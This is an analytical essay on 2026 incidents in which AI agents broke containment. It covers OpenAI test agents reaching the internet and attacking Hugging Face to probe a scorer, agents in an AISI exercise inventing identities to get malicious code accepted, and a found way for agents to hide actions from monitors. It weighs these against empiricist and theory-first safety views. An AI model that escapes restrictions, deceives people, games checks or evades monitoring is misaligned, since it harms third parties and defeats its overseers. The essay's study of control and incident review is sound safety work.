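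OpenAI's own figures, in *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), also point to the impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce passing answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had produced them too. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up that check. If the investigators are right, the agents attacked another company to get round a check that didn't exist, and hiding the solutions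 better would not have stopped them.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a security test, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

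That repair was a small test of learning from failure, and it went badly. OpenAI had found a serious problem and fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but it had not removed what led the agents to look for a way out, and they found another one.

OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. But when it later reviewed its training records, it found that agents had increasingly cheated during training and searched their surroundings for tools they weren't supposed to use, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Even if the combination was rare, OpenAI could probably have forecast parts of it by doing the same review in June.

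### Ten runs out of 122

Later that month, AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during a security exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, which used seven models. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a real person to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the person refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it writes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented any.

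The observed rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent and shared one true rate p, the 95% interval would contain every p that satisfies

|0.082 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/122)

The right-hand side is 1.96 standard errors, and an observed rate falls within that distance of the true rate p about 95% of the time. Solving for p gives a range of about 4.5% to 14.4%.

This range is weak evidence of how often the same models misbehave in ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and had the developers' security filters switched off, which is not how the public gets these models. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If the 122 runs provided only as much information as 40 independent ones, the range would widen to about 3% to 21%.

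The average also depends on the mix of models tested, because the models differed widely. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs of Mythos 5 (21%), in 1 of 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and in none of the 44 runs of the other five models.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made agents think they couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding its scope. But others exceeded it even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly, so impossible tasks don't fully explain what happened. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that the people they were dealing with were real.

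AISI had not expected agents to use the internet against real people. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved.

### Pauses, fixes and another escape

The companies did change course. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had halted external security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had also caused trouble outside AISI's tests. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that in September the company disclosed a fourth case of a model getting into other organisations' systems without permission.

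OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of what agents write while they reason. It says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim after studying the case, so it isn't a prediction.

A better test came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run escaped its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises a lawsuit in which California's attorney general describes the episode. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. No court has tested these allegations. If they are accurate, detection had become much faster, since in July the alarm that exposed the agents came 11 days after they first gained access to the internet.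 But containment had failed again, and the response took much longer than the half hour that OpenAI's August plan allowed for ruling out a false alarm.

OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days and set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their restrictions, moved between systems and reached the internet, but OpenAI found no easy way for them to do this while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed training on 1 October. Finding these weaknesses on purpose was a clear improvement on learning about them from an attack.

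In October, the outside groups METR and Redwood reported that an earlier pilot review had revealed another weakness, a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. Bowman's bumpers are meant to produce this response, and it is the year's best example of a test working as intended, although it shows only that the tests caught this particular problem.

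### A chief scientist without a theory

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, concedes much of what advocates of the theory-first standard say about the present. He writes, "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization," and doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He calls the study of AI systems largely an experimental science, whose results sometimes surprise the experimenters.

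Pachocki's example is the attack on Hugging Face. The agents didn't try to manipulate people, which was one boundary they respected, but they crossed others, against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. Someone with a good theory of generalisation could have predicted which boundaries would hold, whereas Pachocki could identify them only after the attack.

He is also wary of relying on a good character learned from text, the approach the persona selection model describes. He thinks that if developers train such a model hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. The critics of personas for superintelligence raised a similar worry, but he runs this kind of training himself.

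Pachocki thinks that without a theory, checking whether alignment methods work is arguably even more important than the methods themselves. For these checks, OpenAI has mainly relied on reading its models' written reasoning. It tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But he reports that OpenAI can rely on the reasoning less and less, because newer models mix it with conversations that developers have to supervise, are better at manipulating it, and can do more without writing anything down.

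He concludes that companies must scale up their systems only as fast as their confidence in safety allows, and that no company has enough confidence to continue at full speed for much longer. An advocate of the theory-first standard might ask why he wants to slow down rather than stop. His strongest argument for continuing is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. That argument gets weaker if governments can make everyone wait, and he wants them to prioritize international coordination.

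If he is right to doubt that a theory can be found without more powerful AI, a theory-first developer who refuses to build anything more powerful until the theory exists may never get it. Avoiding this would require an AI that is capable enough to help with the research but still weak enough to contain. The July agents make it harder to be confident that developers can tell when an AI has become too capable to contain.

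### Two readings of the same failures

Empiricists can point out that the failures came early, that people survived them, and that they led to changes. OpenAI now detects escapes much faster and attacks its own defences before resuming training. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. Researchers learned without a theory that agents given impossible tasks might organise themselves, and they can now study how that happens.

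Theory-first critics can reply that assurances failed as soon as conditions changed. OpenAI's isolation measures failed, then the repair failed, and AISI's old judgment about internet access no longer held for newer models. A system able to take over the world would not have needed the 11 days it took OpenAI to notice the July agents, and after a takeover there would have been no August report on the lessons learned.

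People's survival doesn't favour either reading. Neither side claimed that the models of July 2026 could take over the world, so both would have expected people to survive. The Earth's survival was weak evidence in the collider argument for much the same reason.

The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no evidence that they wanted power for its own sake, so their motives don't support the more frightening reading either. But nobody knows how far they would have gone. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether agents would have done something worse in different circumstances, and whether planned fixes would reliably address the root causes.

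The record so far shows more success at noticing failures than at preventing them. It supports the theory-first premise that results from one set of conditions transfer poorly to another, at least for agents that search hard for ways around obstacles. But the September escape seems to have been noticed within minutes, so the record doesn't support the claim that people can learn nothing useful without a theory.

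### Evidence that would separate them

Counting incidents won't settle the question. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times and had made 27 of these cases public. Nobody can calculate a rate from these figures without knowing the number of runs. The totals would also rise if companies looked harder for incidents, as OpenAI has done since July.

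Testing a fix in conditions its designers never saw would be more informative. After the attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. But it measured this on the same security test. Suppose agents on that test go out of bounds in 20% of runs without those protections and 0.2% with them. Outsiders could then choose a new kind of task, confirm that unprotected agents also go out of bounds in about 20% of runs there, and run the protected agents 1,000 times. There should be about 2 incidents if the protection carries over fully, and about 200 if it doesn't carry over at all. OpenAI would have to record its forecast first, and the agents would have to be unable to tell that they were being tested.

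A second experiment could check OpenAI's explanation. Researchers could train two versions of a small model, one with some impossible tasks and rewards for getting round restrictions, and one without either, then put both in an unfamiliar environment. If only the first searched for a way out, as they had predicted, they would have found a cause of the behaviour and not just another escape route to block. If both did, the explanation would be incomplete. Repeated successful predictions about more capable models would favour the empiricists, while new kinds of failure that nobody had predicted would favour the critics.

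Outsiders would need enough access to score the forecasts. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. The investigators spent six days at the company and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. One reader of the LessWrong version objected to these terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that American air-accident investigators have.

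In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR and three other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Apollo Research, one of the four, will look for signs that models are sabotaging work or hiding bad behaviour. But it can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material, so Apollo might not be able to investigate a failure that nobody expected.
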